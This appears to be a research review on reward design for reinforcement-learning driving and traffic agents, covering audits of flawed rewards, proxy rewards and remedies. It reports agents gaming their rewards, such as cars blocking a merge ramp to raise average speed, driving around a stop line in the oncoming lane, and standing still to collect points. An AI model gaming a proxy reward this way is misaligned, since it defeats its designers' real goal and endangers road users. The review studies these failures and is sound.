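CARLA's reward function gave 1 point per metre. A car that crashed halfway through a 1-kilometre trip earned 500 points for distance and 3 for gaining speed. It lost 2 points for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for total damage, if damage runs from 0 to 1, as the researchers interpreted it. The damage penalty would have to be about 25 million times larger for staying parked to score higher.

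CIRL gave the car its speed in kilometres per hour as points every tenth of a second, so its collision penalty of 100 was less serious than it looks. At 60 km/h, the car made up that penalty in less than 0.2 seconds. It lost 1,000 points for spending one second in the oncoming lane, ten times the penalty for hitting another vehicle.

One problem is that these rewards increase with distance, so half a trip earns about half the points. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with two ride services. One always drops its passengers halfway, and the other completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. A reward for the share of the route covered gives both services the same average, but the researchers would much rather use the one that cancels.

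### How much crash risk does a reward allow?

A reward can rank parking above a certain crash and still favour very dangerous driving. The third check therefore looks for the indifference point, which is the probability p of completing the trip at which driving and parking have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

Suppose a completed trip earns 10 points, a crash loses 5 and parking earns 0. If the car completes a trip with probability p and otherwise crashes, driving and parking have the same expected score when 10p − 5(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 1/3. A car that crashes on two of every three trips therefore scores as well on average by driving as by parking.

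To make such figures easier to judge, the researchers converted them to distance per crash:

distance per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

The fraction is the number of completed trips per crash, and the 0.5 is the half-trip that ends in the crash. With p = 1/3 and trips of 10 kilometres, the result is (0.5 + 0.5) × 10 = 10 kilometres. Under this reward, driving a car that crashes every 11 kilometres is better than not driving it.

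Seven of the nine published rewards have no indifference point, because even a car that is certain to crash outscores a parked one. The junction reward's indifference point is p = 0.835, or about five completed crossings per crash. Each crossing is only about 20 metres long, so this is one crash every 0.11 kilometres. For LeTS-Drive, p is 0.962, or about 25 completed trips of 40 metres per crash, which is one crash every 1.02 kilometres.

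Knox and colleagues compared these distances with a rough estimate for legally drunk American drivers aged 16 to 17. American society lets people of that age drive but forbids drunk driving, so the risk it accepts should be lower than the risk these drivers pose. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the drunk teenagers'. Even under the strictest, LeTS-Drive's, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as they did would still be acceptable.

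The crash penalty would have to be much larger to require a policy to crash as rarely as ordinary drivers do. Cornelisse and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres for the United States, and one crash per 24,800 kilometres for the more difficult streets of San Francisco. In the example with 10-kilometre trips, if a completed trip still earned 10 points, the penalty for a crash would have to rise from 5 points to about 25,000 to require the San Francisco rate, and to about 800,000 to require the national one.

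### Would a realistic penalty stop the car from learning?

Knox and colleagues argue that the true reward should express the risk people would accept on a real road, and should not change with the car's current skill. They say the objection that such collision penalties would teach an untrained car to stay still confuses this goal with the method of training. The designer can start from a policy that already drives well, or raise the collision weight in stages during training. The early leniency is temporary, so it does not change which policies are optimal in the end.

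The reward in PHASE, a multi-vehicle motorway simulator by Qiu and colleagues, includes a variable for how far training has advanced and a progress term that guides vehicles towards their goals, especially early in training. *SCORP* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026), which also covers multiple vehicles, first trained a planner to imitate recorded human driving, then improved it with reinforcement learning. In one scene, the planner trained only by imitation caused a crash during a left turn. After 1 million steps of reinforcement learning, it yielded more cautiously, which slowed traffic. After 10 million, it avoided the crash without the delay.

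Across all test scenes, the collision rate fell only from 2.04% to 1.89%, not much more than the variation between repeated tests. *SCORP* also weights collisions only twice as heavily as progress. These results suggest that a good starting policy can keep cars moving, but they don't show that the staged approach works with penalties thousands of times larger than the reward for arriving.

### Tuning the reward until the car looks right

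Eight of the ten author teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a car, watched how it drove, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied.

Tuning reward weights by trial and error can produce a car that drives well in the designer's tests, but the weights may suit only the algorithm, traffic and training time used during tuning. Designers often train the final version for longer, which may reveal behaviour that did not appear in the shorter runs. Trial and error also biases comparisons between algorithms in favour of the one used to tune the reward.

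The researchers accept trial and error in two cases. A designer may tune shaping terms, which are part of the training method, if the true reward is kept separate. A designer may also correct the true reward after a trained car's behavior shows that it measured the wrong outcome. For example, a designer may raise the collision weight because people consider crashes worse than the formula implied, but may not change it merely because one algorithm then learns faster.

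The researchers found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because designers adjust rewards by trial and error and would notice a car that circled forever to collect progress points. Subtler faults are easier to miss. To find them, the researchers suggest taking a recorded trip that contains some bad behaviour, changing as little as possible to remove it, and comparing the returns of the two trips. If the original trip has the higher return, the reward probably encourages the bad behaviour.

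The other checks cover missing or redundant terms in the reward and missing details in the paper. A reward that omits passenger comfort does not penalise violent braking, and one that penalises both collisions and repair bills counts damage to the car twice. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode. The time step matters because it affects how heavily a collision counts. In CIRL, giving the same points once a second instead of ten times a second would make the collision penalty ten times larger relative to the reward for driving.

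Knox and colleagues propose expressing every outcome in money instead of tuning the weights. The weights would come from evidence about what people will pay to reduce a risk. Government agencies already value risks to life this way, and the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. This helps with choosing weights but not with fairness, because small gains to many people can still offset a large loss to one person in the total.

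### How much weight can the audit bear?

The sample ends before the audit's release in 2021. One of the seven rewards that ranked the crash above parking came from a racing game, which should not be judged by the standards of a real road. Excluding it leaves six out of eight. Another of the seven came from a highway task with a minimum speed of 40 km/h. The car could not park there, so the researchers compared the crash with not sending the car out at all.

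The estimates also depend on assumed speeds, trip lengths and time limits. In LeTS-Drive, a parked car loses points only for elapsed time, so doubling the assumed limit of two minutes would cut the distance per crash from 1.02 kilometres to about 0.42. The human figures include only crashes reported to the police, whereas many of the rewards penalise any contact. This makes the gap look larger than it is, but neither this difference nor the assumptions come close to explaining a factor of 2,000.

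The audit evaluates reward formulas, not trained cars. All nine rewards give their highest score to a completed trip, so the ranking of a crash against parking matters when the car has no safe way to finish. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an obstacle blocking the car's path. If the car loses points for every step it waits, the total loss can eventually exceed the collision penalty, and the car scores higher by driving into the obstacle.

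### The same test on newer rewards for many vehicles

Cornelisse and colleagues trained up to 64 simulated cars at once in scenes lasting nine seconds. Each car received 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. A parked car scored 0. If a crash ends the trip, it scores −0.75, so parking is better. The indifference point is

0 = p − 0.75(1 − p), so p = 3/7

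and the distance per crash is 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25 trip lengths. But cars in this simulator carry on after a collision. One that hits another car and still arrives scores 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, which beats staying parked.

The trained cars were much safer than one would expect from these figures. In new scenes, 99.81% reached their destinations and about one in 230 collided. They were still far less safe than human drivers. At an average speed of 10 metres per second, they would collide roughly once every 20 kilometres. The low penalty would matter most where a car could get through only by forcing its way past another.

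*Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control*, a 2026 study of 16 vehicles at a highway merge, has a reward that fails the test more clearly. *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control* sets the collision penalty at 40, which its authors describe as large in order to prioritise safety. Every tenth of a second, the fleet also earns 0.5 times the average speed on the highway plus 0.9 times the average speed on the merging road. Suppose traffic on both roads moves at 10 metres per second and every car is at its target speed. Ignoring the very small terms for fuel and comfort, each step earns

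0.5 × 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 14 points

The fleet therefore makes up the collision penalty in about 0.3 seconds. If it drives for 20 seconds, covering half of the 400-metre highway, and then crashes, it scores 200 × 14 − 40 = 2,760. A stationary fleet scores far less. It earns nothing for speed, loses 3 points a step for each car that misses its target speed, and receives a further penalty for waiting.

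Here too, training reduced collisions substantially, and the fleet ended with fewer than SUMO's standard driver model. A likely reason is that a collision ends the episode, so the fleet loses the reward it could have earned afterwards, on top of the stated penalty. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, this loss can reach about 1,400 points, or 35 times the stated penalty. It shrinks towards the end of an episode, when there is little reward left to earn, although a crash is just as harmful then.

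The reward in *SCORP* shows why a full description matters, because its formula can be read in two ways that weigh collisions very differently. Bai and colleagues publish weights of 8 for collisions, 1 for leaving the road and 4 for progress, and score plans over four seconds. If a vehicle can receive the full progress score in every tenth of a second, the penalty for one step of overlap with another vehicle equals the maximum progress reward for 0.2 seconds of driving. If the full score covers the whole four seconds, the same penalty is twice the maximum progress reward.

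For some newer designs, a single indifference point would be misleading. Sisask and colleagues draw each car's collision weight at random between 0 and 1, so that the traffic includes cars that are barely penalized for crashing as well as careful ones. In *CARGO*, each car has its own limit on a safety cost that rises with collisions and short times to collision. A policy that crashed too often would break the limit whatever its reward, so the crash-or-park test would have to include both.

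### What recent reviews found

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes weighted sums as the typical form of current driving rewards. Abouelazm and colleagues found that most of the papers they reviewed simply added the terms together, while others tuned the weights by hand. Nine papers left out comfort, and none adapted the reward to the driving context, such as the weather or the type of road. The simplest safety terms penalised a minor bump as heavily as hitting a pedestrian at speed.

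Shaping also remains common. In *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) examined around 100 papers that trained single cars in CARLA. Collision penalties, speed control and penalties for straying from the lane centre were among the most frequent reward terms. They list lane-centring as a safety term, whereas Knox and colleagues count it as shaping. Multi-vehicle rewards also include shaping. For example, the reward in *Z-Merge* (2025), a study of highway merging, penalises unnecessary lane changes and times to collision below 1.2 seconds. None of these reviews repeats the crash-or-park count, so it is unclear whether seven in nine would still be typical.

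Researchers also disagree about how to improve the safety term. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a collision penalty with a continuous penalty for risky driving, based on measures such as time to collision. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) argues that simple safety terms miss much of the complexity of real roads, and builds a risk term from ideas such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Many such terms would count as shaping under the first of the eight checks. They are still useful, because a car can learn far more from near misses than from rare crashes. A designer can include these terms while defining the true reward separately, and report the return with and without them.

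Apart from the eight checks, Abouelazm and colleagues found no general framework for validating a driving reward, and they consider the checks hard to apply by hand. A designer can easily work out two or three returns, but can't list every traffic situation in which a formula might encourage bad driving. Abouelazm and colleagues suggest using software to generate dangerous scenes automatically, then observing how the trained car behaves in them.

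## What did traffic agents do when trained on plausible but wrong rewards?

The audit of published rewards compared formulas, so it could not show how often a flawed formula leads to bad driving. Pan and colleagues tested this directly by writing a true reward for each of several tasks, training agents on a plausible but faulty proxy, and scoring the agents on the true reward. Researchers still use their traffic tasks to test ways of preventing reward hacking.

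### Three kinds of error

The traffic tasks ran in Flow, an extension of the SUMO simulator for training automated vehicles. Most cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a widely used formula for human driving in which drivers go as fast as they can but slow down when they get too close to the car ahead. A single learned policy set the acceleration of the other cars, using the position and speed of each one and of the cars directly in front of and behind it. In one road layout, cars merged from a ramp onto a highway. In the other, one to four policy-controlled cars and 10 to 20 human-model cars drove through a bottleneck where four lanes narrowed to two and then to one.

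Pan and colleagues sorted their proxies by the kind of mistake. A misweighted proxy gives the right terms the wrong relative importance. A proxy with an ontological error replaces the goal with a different concept, such as average speed instead of commute time. A proxy with a scope error measures the right thing over too small an area. For example, a city that monitors speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

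For the traffic agents, the true reward favoured short commutes and gentle acceleration. The table shows the results for each proxy reward as the researchers trained larger neural networks.

| Kind of error | Proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lane | Yes | Yes |
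| Wrong concept | Average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong scope | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |

The other five proxies came from a simulated COVID-19 response, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. Across all four environments, five of the nine proxies lowered the true reward, and four of those five produced a sudden shift.

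The researchers also chose the "true" reward. In the insulin task, the true reward was based on the cost of treatment and the proxy on the patient's health risk, so the failure was a policy that kept the patient safer at greater expense. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later used the same task with health as the true reward and cost as the proxy.

### How blocking a ramp raises average speed

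At the merge, small networks rewarded for average speed let the ramp cars join the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the ramp cars. The highway cars greatly outnumbered them and no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose. Average commute time also rose, because the ramp cars were stuck.

An invented example shows how both can happen at once. Ten cars each have 3 kilometres to drive, nine of them on the highway and one on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all ten travel at 25 metres per second and every trip takes 120 seconds. If it stops, the other nine travel at 30 metres per second and finish in 100 seconds. During that time the average speed is

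(9 × 30 + 0)/10 = 27 metres per second

which is higher than before. But if the ramp car waits ten minutes and then drives at 30 metres per second, its trip takes 700 seconds. The average commute is then

(9 × 100 + 700)/10 = 160 seconds

A stopped car contributes zero to the average speed no matter how long it waits, but its commute time grows with every second.

Whether the reward favours blocking the ramp also depends on the traffic mix. With eight cars on the highway and two on the ramp, stopping both ramp cars gives an average speed of only 24 metres per second, so merging scores higher.

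Average commute time can also fail to reflect harm to one driver. In the first example, the average gets worse only if the ramp car waits more than 200 seconds.

### Larger networks and sudden shifts

Pan and colleagues' largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as their smallest, depending on the task. They call a sudden change in behaviour at some network size a phase transition. A designer who had tested only small networks on the merging task would have seen cars join the highway normally, with no sign that a larger network would stop them.

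Action precision and training length also affected the true reward, as network size did. In one traffic test, the researchers rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. Smaller steps gave the policy more precise control, but the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In Riverraid, longer training on a proxy with too small a penalty for jerky movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Pan and colleagues had counted that kind of error in Riverraid as harmless based on network size, so the total of five harmful proxies depends partly on how one measures capability.

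More capable agents sometimes did better on the true reward. Another Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and scored more points. But some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could collect the proxy reward safely.

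To check whether these proxies were poor measures from the start, Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation between proxy and true rewards over 30 runs, both early in training and for the policy with the highest proxy reward. In most cases the correlation was clearly positive. It fell during training but stayed high, and hacking still occurred. The exception was the merge task with average speed as the proxy, where the correlation was negative. The evidence that hacking can occur despite a positive correlation therefore comes from the other tasks, not from this best-known case.

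### Could a detector find the bad policies?

If the true reward is hard to measure, a designer might look for policies that behave unusually. Pan and colleagues gave each detector a trusted policy that people had checked and found acceptable. The detector compared the actions an unknown policy chose while driving with those the trusted policy would have chosen in the same situations, and treated larger differences as more suspicious.

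The researchers scored the detectors by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen bad policy looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect detector scores 100%, and guessing scores 50%. The Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance are standard measures of how much two probability distributions differ.

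| Task | Bad policies | Average Jensen-Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, wrong scope | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, wrong concept | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID-19, wrong concept | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

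Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, and a designer would not know in advance which detector to use. The test sets were also small. The first row has seven bad policies and three acceptable ones, or 21 possible pairs, so a different result for one pair would change the score by almost 5 percentage points. One author labelled the policies by comparing their true rewards, and the team left out ambiguous cases. Detection could be harder in practice, where such cases would remain.

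### What one policy can show about many learners

Pan and colleagues deliberately built errors into the rewards, so their results don't show how often designers make such mistakes. The harm in their traffic tasks was delay, not collisions. A stopped car on a real ramp could also be dangerous, but the true reward had no term for crashes, and the simulated drivers braked whenever they got too close to another car. The size of the effect on a real road is unknown, given the limits of rule-based driver models that Rahmani and colleagues describe.

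A single policy controlled all the learning cars, so there was no conflict between learners and no bad equilibrium for them to reach. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of a wrong reward, but it doesn't show what happens when many agents learn independently.

Some of the result should carry over to ramp cars that each learn separately but share the average-speed reward. If blocking the ramp gave the highest possible reward, it would also be an equilibrium, and better credit assignment would only help the cars find it sooner.

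If each car were instead rewarded for its own speed, a ramp car would reduce its reward by stopping, so this particular hack would disappear. Individual rewards can cause other failures, as the routing experiments showed. Pan and colleagues did not test individual rewards.

### Defining reward hacking by correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a definition of reward hacking that would separate reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the goal. The definition also had to set a threshold for hacking, since a merely mediocre policy may not count. An earlier definition of an "unhackable" proxy was too strict to be useful, because only rescaled versions of the true reward met it.

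One definition of reward hacking starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving. A proxy reward is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r, for some r above zero, over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy.

Average speed at the merge meets this definition of a proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes under a base policy modelled on human driving. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation because they measured it on policies during and after training, which reach different situations. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so a designer who checked the proxy against ordinary traffic would probably miss the flaw.

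Laidlaw and colleagues then proved a lower bound on the true reward. Let π be the trained policy, π₀ the base policy, R the true reward and R̃ the proxy. J is the expected return, scaled to an average per step, and σ is the standard deviation of a reward under the base policy. Then

[J(π, R) − J(π₀, R)]/σ_R ≥ (1/r) · {[J(π, R̃) − J(π₀, R̃)]/σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²)}

The first term in the curly brackets is the gain in proxy reward. The second is a penalty for doing things the base policy rarely does. The chi-squared divergence, χ², compares how often the trained and base policies reach each situation and take each action there. If the base policy spends 0.1% of its time stopped on the ramp and the trained policy spends 10%, χ² is at least 9.8.

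Suppose r is 0.6 and training raises the proxy reward by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the bound is (1 − 0.8)/0.6 = 0.33, so the true reward must have risen. If χ² is 4, the bound is (1 − 1.6)/0.6 = −1, so the true reward may have fallen. The bound doesn't apply if the trained policy does something the base policy never does.

This led to a training method called Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), which maximises the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ². A second neural network estimates χ² by learning to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. The table gives the median true reward at the merge over five training runs.

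| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −2,280 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57,380 |
| Trained on the proxy with a penalty on actions only | −1,290 |
| Trained with ORPO | −1,150 |
| Trained on the true reward | −930 |

Training on the proxy alone produced a result about 25 times worse than the base policy's. ORPO achieved more than four-fifths of the improvement that training on the true reward produced. But for each method, Laidlaw and colleagues reported the penalty strength that did best on the true reward, which a designer would not normally be able to measure.

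The method in the third row penalises unusual actions but not unusual situations, an approach that is common in training language models. It did almost as well as ORPO in traffic. In the insulin task it did no better than the base policy, which ORPO improved on substantially. Giving slightly too little insulin each time looks almost normal but eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Pan and colleagues' detectors also compared actions, which may help explain why they missed some bad policies.

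### Training for the worst plausible reward

ORPO trusts one proxy and limits how far the policy can move from familiar behaviour. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead consider every reward function that has a correlation of r with the proxy under the base policy. They look for the policy with the best result under the least favourable of these rewards. If P is the gain in proxy reward, measured in standard deviations, the worst possible change in the true reward is

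r·P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²)

also in standard deviations. With r = 0.6, P = 1 and χ² = 4, this gives −0.79, compared with −1 from the earlier bound. The new formula is less pessimistic because it gives the exact worst case.

The researchers tested their method, Max-Min, at the same merge. The proxy combined speed, acceleration and the gap between vehicles, and the true reward used commute time instead of speed. They also tested a linear version, which considers only weighted sums of known terms. The base policy's true reward was −1,004, so these scores are on a different scale from Laidlaw and colleagues' figures.

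| Method | True reward | Worst case, any allowed reward | Worst case, terms in the proxy | Worst case, terms in the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | −666 | −19,600 | −0.69 | −0.83 |
| ORPO with a better-trained second network | −799 | −13,500 | −0.44 | −0.45 |
| Max-Min | −750 | −268 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Linear Max-Min | −675 | −11,900 | 0.20 | −0.12 |

All four methods beat the base policy on the true reward, ORPO by the largest margin. Max-Min had by far the best worst case, but at −268 it was still extremely poor. Under some reward function consistent with the proxy, its policy would score 268 standard deviations below the base policy. Only a worst case above zero would rule out reward hacking, so the theory did not guarantee any of these improvements.

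The linear version had a positive worst case, 0.20, when the true reward could be any allowed weighting of the terms in the proxy. Its worst case fell to −0.12 when the true reward included commute time, which the proxy left out. In this test, the method protected against wrong weights but not against a proxy that used the wrong concept, which was the error that led to the blocked ramp.

Max-Min's performance also depended heavily on r. Liu and colleagues trained it with nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, and it beat the base policy only at 0.3 and 0.4. At the other seven, the true reward was between −1,034 and −1,428, which counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. ORPO, with penalties matched to the same nine values, did worse than the base policy at two of them. However, the researchers chose r = 0.3 for Max-Min because it had the best worst-case performance, so they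 could make a good choice without using the true reward.

They also found a problem in the original ORPO software. In the traffic task, the error of the network that estimates χ² stayed at about 1.4, roughly what guessing would give. Training that network properly improved ORPO's worst case but lowered its true reward. It is therefore unclear how much of ORPO's success at the merge came from the mechanism in the theorem.

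Both methods need a base policy that already behaves acceptably. A fleet that stays close to human-like driving may also miss better ways to coordinate. In both studies, a single policy again controlled all the learning cars at the merge, so neither study tested independent learners.

### The same proxy at traffic lights

Rewarding average speed failed badly at the merge but has worked well for traffic lights. *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (2020) compared rewards at a simulated junction in Greater Manchester, with realistic sensors and traffic levels. Maximising speed gave the lowest average waiting times at every level of demand. The lights had to follow a realistic sequence, which may have made it harder to keep one road's traffic waiting indefinitely.

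Schumacher, Adriano and Giese (2023), in *Challenges in Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-based Traffic Signal Control*, wanted to reduce carbon dioxide emissions at a simulated crossroads. Every five seconds, the agent chose which of two directions should have a green light. An agent trained with a reward based directly on emissions improved during the first episode, then stopped improving and ended with higher emissions than an agent trained on average speed. The reward measured what the researchers wanted to reduce, but emissions also depend on many things the agent can't control, so it learned little from that reward.

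Combining proxies had unexpected effects. Rewarding short queues alone reduced emissions only modestly. Rewarding gentle braking alone did not reduce them, and higher rewards went with higher emissions, possibly because cars standing in a queue don't brake. But giving the two terms equal weight produced the lowest emissions of all. The speed reward worked well alone, but adding the queue term made the results worse unless that term's weight was close to zero.

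*Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019) also warns that small changes in reward weights can produce very different results. A designer therefore can't predict how a combined reward will perform by testing each term separately.

If weights are this sensitive, a reward tuned for one traffic pattern might fail in another, as the example with eight or nine highway cars suggests. The evidence for this from traffic lights is fairly weak. Schumacher and colleagues report that some rewards did not work equally well in their two scenarios, one with steady traffic and one with a peak that exceeded the junction's capacity. But equal weights for queues and braking were best in both. They also cite a survey in which only seven of 21 studies tested their systems in distinct traffic scenarios.

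A trained controller can do worse when traffic changes. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026), a controller trained on one pattern of journeys worked well on similar patterns but less well on very different ones. Training on several patterns made it consistently better than conventional lights that respond to traffic, even in unfamiliar conditions. This suggests that the controller had seen too little variety, not that its reward was wrong. To test whether the reward itself transfers, researchers would need to retrain a controller in the new traffic with the old reward weights and compare it with one trained there with retuned weights.

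Changes in vehicle types have received even less attention. *Lyapunov Function Consistent Adaptive Network Signal Control* (2022) notes that most traffic-light research assumes all vehicles are passenger cars. A reward that counts the vehicles in a queue, for example, would treat a loaded truck and a small car alike.

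## When have hand-written rewards produced safe driving?

Some hand-written scalar rewards have produced cars that rarely crash, at least in simulation. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) give the clearest example in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. They trained a single policy to control every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian in Gigaflow, a traffic simulator that researchers at Apple built for self-play.

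### One formula, many kinds of driver

The Gigaflow reward adds up nine terms. The table shows the five with the largest weights.

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | +1 |
| Hitting a vehicle or pedestrian | −(0 to 3), and a further −0.1 for each metre per second of speed |
| Leaving the road | −(0 to 3) |
| Crossing the stop line at a red light | −(0 to 1) |
| Exceeding a comfort limit | −(0 to 0.1) at each step |

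The other terms are small rewards for following the lane and moving forwards, and small penalties for reversing and for elapsed time.

Where the table gives a range, the simulator draws a weight at random for each agent at the start of each episode. Agents observe their own weights but not anyone else's. A cautious car may therefore meet one whose reward gives little weight to red lights, and has to learn to watch for such cars. The simulator also makes up to 5% of agents occasionally unable to see other vehicles, and makes up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

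Random weights also let the designer postpone the difficult choice of final weights until after training. The trained policy can drive in many styles, so the designer can compare them without retraining. For their main safety test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues set the collision, off-road and red-light weights to their maximum values.

Even the maximum collision penalty is small. At 20 metres per second it is 3 + 2 = 5 points, while a trip with three waypoints and a destination earns 4. If every crash ends the trip before the first waypoint, and the smaller terms are ignored, a car that crashes on four of every nine trips scores as well as a parked one. From its formula alone, this reward looks much like the published ones that failed the crash-or-park test.

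Gigaflow trained at an unusual scale, running 38,400 simulated worlds at once, each with up to 150 agents. The agents drove 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight graphics processors. The run cost under $8,000, or less than $5 per million kilometres.

Most of this driving was uneventful, so the policy learned little from it. The training program therefore discarded about 80% of the steps and kept those where an action turned out clearly better or worse than expected. Without this filter, the cars failed to reach as many as 5% of their goals in time.

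The researchers also adjusted the simulator to suit the reward. An agent that discounts later rewards may run a red light if the wait is long enough, so they capped red lights at 10 seconds during training. They also watched recordings of crashes to find software bugs, because crashes were so infrequent that even a rare bug could cause most of the remaining incidents.

### Three million kilometres between incidents

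In the main safety test, the cars averaged more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents, defined as any collision or departure from the road. This is more than three times the American average between police-reported crashes, but the comparison favours the simulated cars. All the traffic consisted of copies of the same policy with the same cautious weights, and no car had to recognise other road users from camera images. The test also omitted the random disturbances used in training and let the cars make decisions 15 times a second instead of about three.

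The policy did well among unfamiliar drivers too. On nuPlan, a benchmark that starts from recorded traffic and then simulates how other cars react, it scored 93.8 out of 100, compared with 92.2 for the best earlier system. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. The researchers concluded that nine were unavoidable because of faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four involved pedestrians who walked into the car, and two involved other drivers who ran a red light.

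On Waymax, a similar benchmark, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers judged five of these to be avoidable and the policy's fault. The scenes last eight seconds each, or about 98 hours in total, so the policy caused an avoidable collision roughly once every 20 hours. When driving among copies of itself, it went 17.5 years between incidents of any kind. The recorded scenes may be harder than average traffic, and sensor errors or erratic simulated drivers contributed to some of the five collisions. Still, the difference is far too large to treat the 3 million kilometres as an estimate of how safely the policy would drive among other drivers.

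### A reproduction and a loophole

Sisask and colleagues tried to build a similar system for Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use it. They trained it on a map of the city, using neural networks about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and far less training experience. The table compares driving scores on three sets of routes in the CARLA simulator. The score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each violation.

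| CARLA routes | Earlier rule-based driver | Gigaflow | Tartu system (Transformer version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 | 90 | 93 | 29 |
| LAV | 92 | 99 | 17 |
| Longest6 | 83 | 92 | 23 |

The Tartu system collided with vehicles and pedestrians about as often as Gigaflow did. It lost points mainly by taking wrong turns, getting stuck and breaking traffic rules.

Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 of the car's red-light violations. In about 84%, the car had crossed the stop line before the light turned red, which CARLA still counts as a violation if the car hasn't fully entered the junction. In the other 16%, the car avoided the penalty by driving around the stop line in the oncoming lane, because the simulated line covered only the lane entering the junction.

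The reward also had no penalty for ignoring stop signs, because the Tartu map did not distinguish them from give-way signs. Of 117 stop-sign violations, 62% happened when the car had nobody to give way to, but in 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

Gigaflow rarely ran a red light, even though, as far as Sisask and colleagues know, its reward handled traffic lights in a very similar way. A loophole can evidently go unnoticed in one system and cause dangerous driving in another with nearly the same reward.

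### Paying only for progress along the route

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, tested whether a driving reward needs so many terms. They trained one car at a time, so their results concern the reward formula and not the problems of several learners. At each step, the car receives

r = (percentage of the route completed in this step) × (penalty factors) − T

Each penalty factor is 1 by default and falls towards 0 when the car breaks a minor rule, such as the speed limit. A collision or other major violation ends the episode. T is 1 for a collision or a red-light violation and 0 otherwise. The whole route is worth 100 points, so the car can't earn more by circling or waiting.

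They compared this with the reward from Roach, an earlier system. Roach's reward adds up separate terms for matching the speed, position and direction that a set of hand-written rules recommends. Which reward worked better depended on the batch size, the number of driving steps the learning algorithm averages over in each update. The table gives CARLA driving scores.

| Reward | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
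|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| Route completion | 21 | 38 |

With large batches, cars trained on the Roach reward stood still on many routes. They scored well for position and direction while stopped, but poorly for speed. Jaeger and colleagues hypothesize that averaging over more steps removes random variation that would otherwise help the car escape such local optima. The Roach reward also gave cars points for standing at red lights, and some learned to sit through a short green light and wait for the next red one.

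Large batches matter because they let many simulators run in parallel. After 300 million training steps, the car with the simpler reward scored 64 on a harder version of the Longest6 routes and had 85% fewer collisions with vehicles than Roach, which scored 22 under its published settings. A rule-based driver scored 73 and had half as many vehicle collisions as the car with the simpler reward, but it drove more slowly and knew in advance which hazards it would meet.

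On nuPlan, the same method scored 90.6 in traffic that reacted to the car, again just behind the best rule-based driver, which scored 92.1. The researchers had to add a bonus for every moment survived, because nuPlan scenes continue after the car finishes its route and the original reward gave it no incentive to avoid crashing after that point.

The route-completion reward also fails the crash-or-park test. A car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a parked car earns 0. The main deterrent to crashing is losing the points for the rest of the route, which shrink as the car nears its destination. With 1% of the route left, a crash loses the car only 2 points. Jaeger and colleagues did not report whether crashes were more common near the end.

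### Three terms and ten thousand scenes

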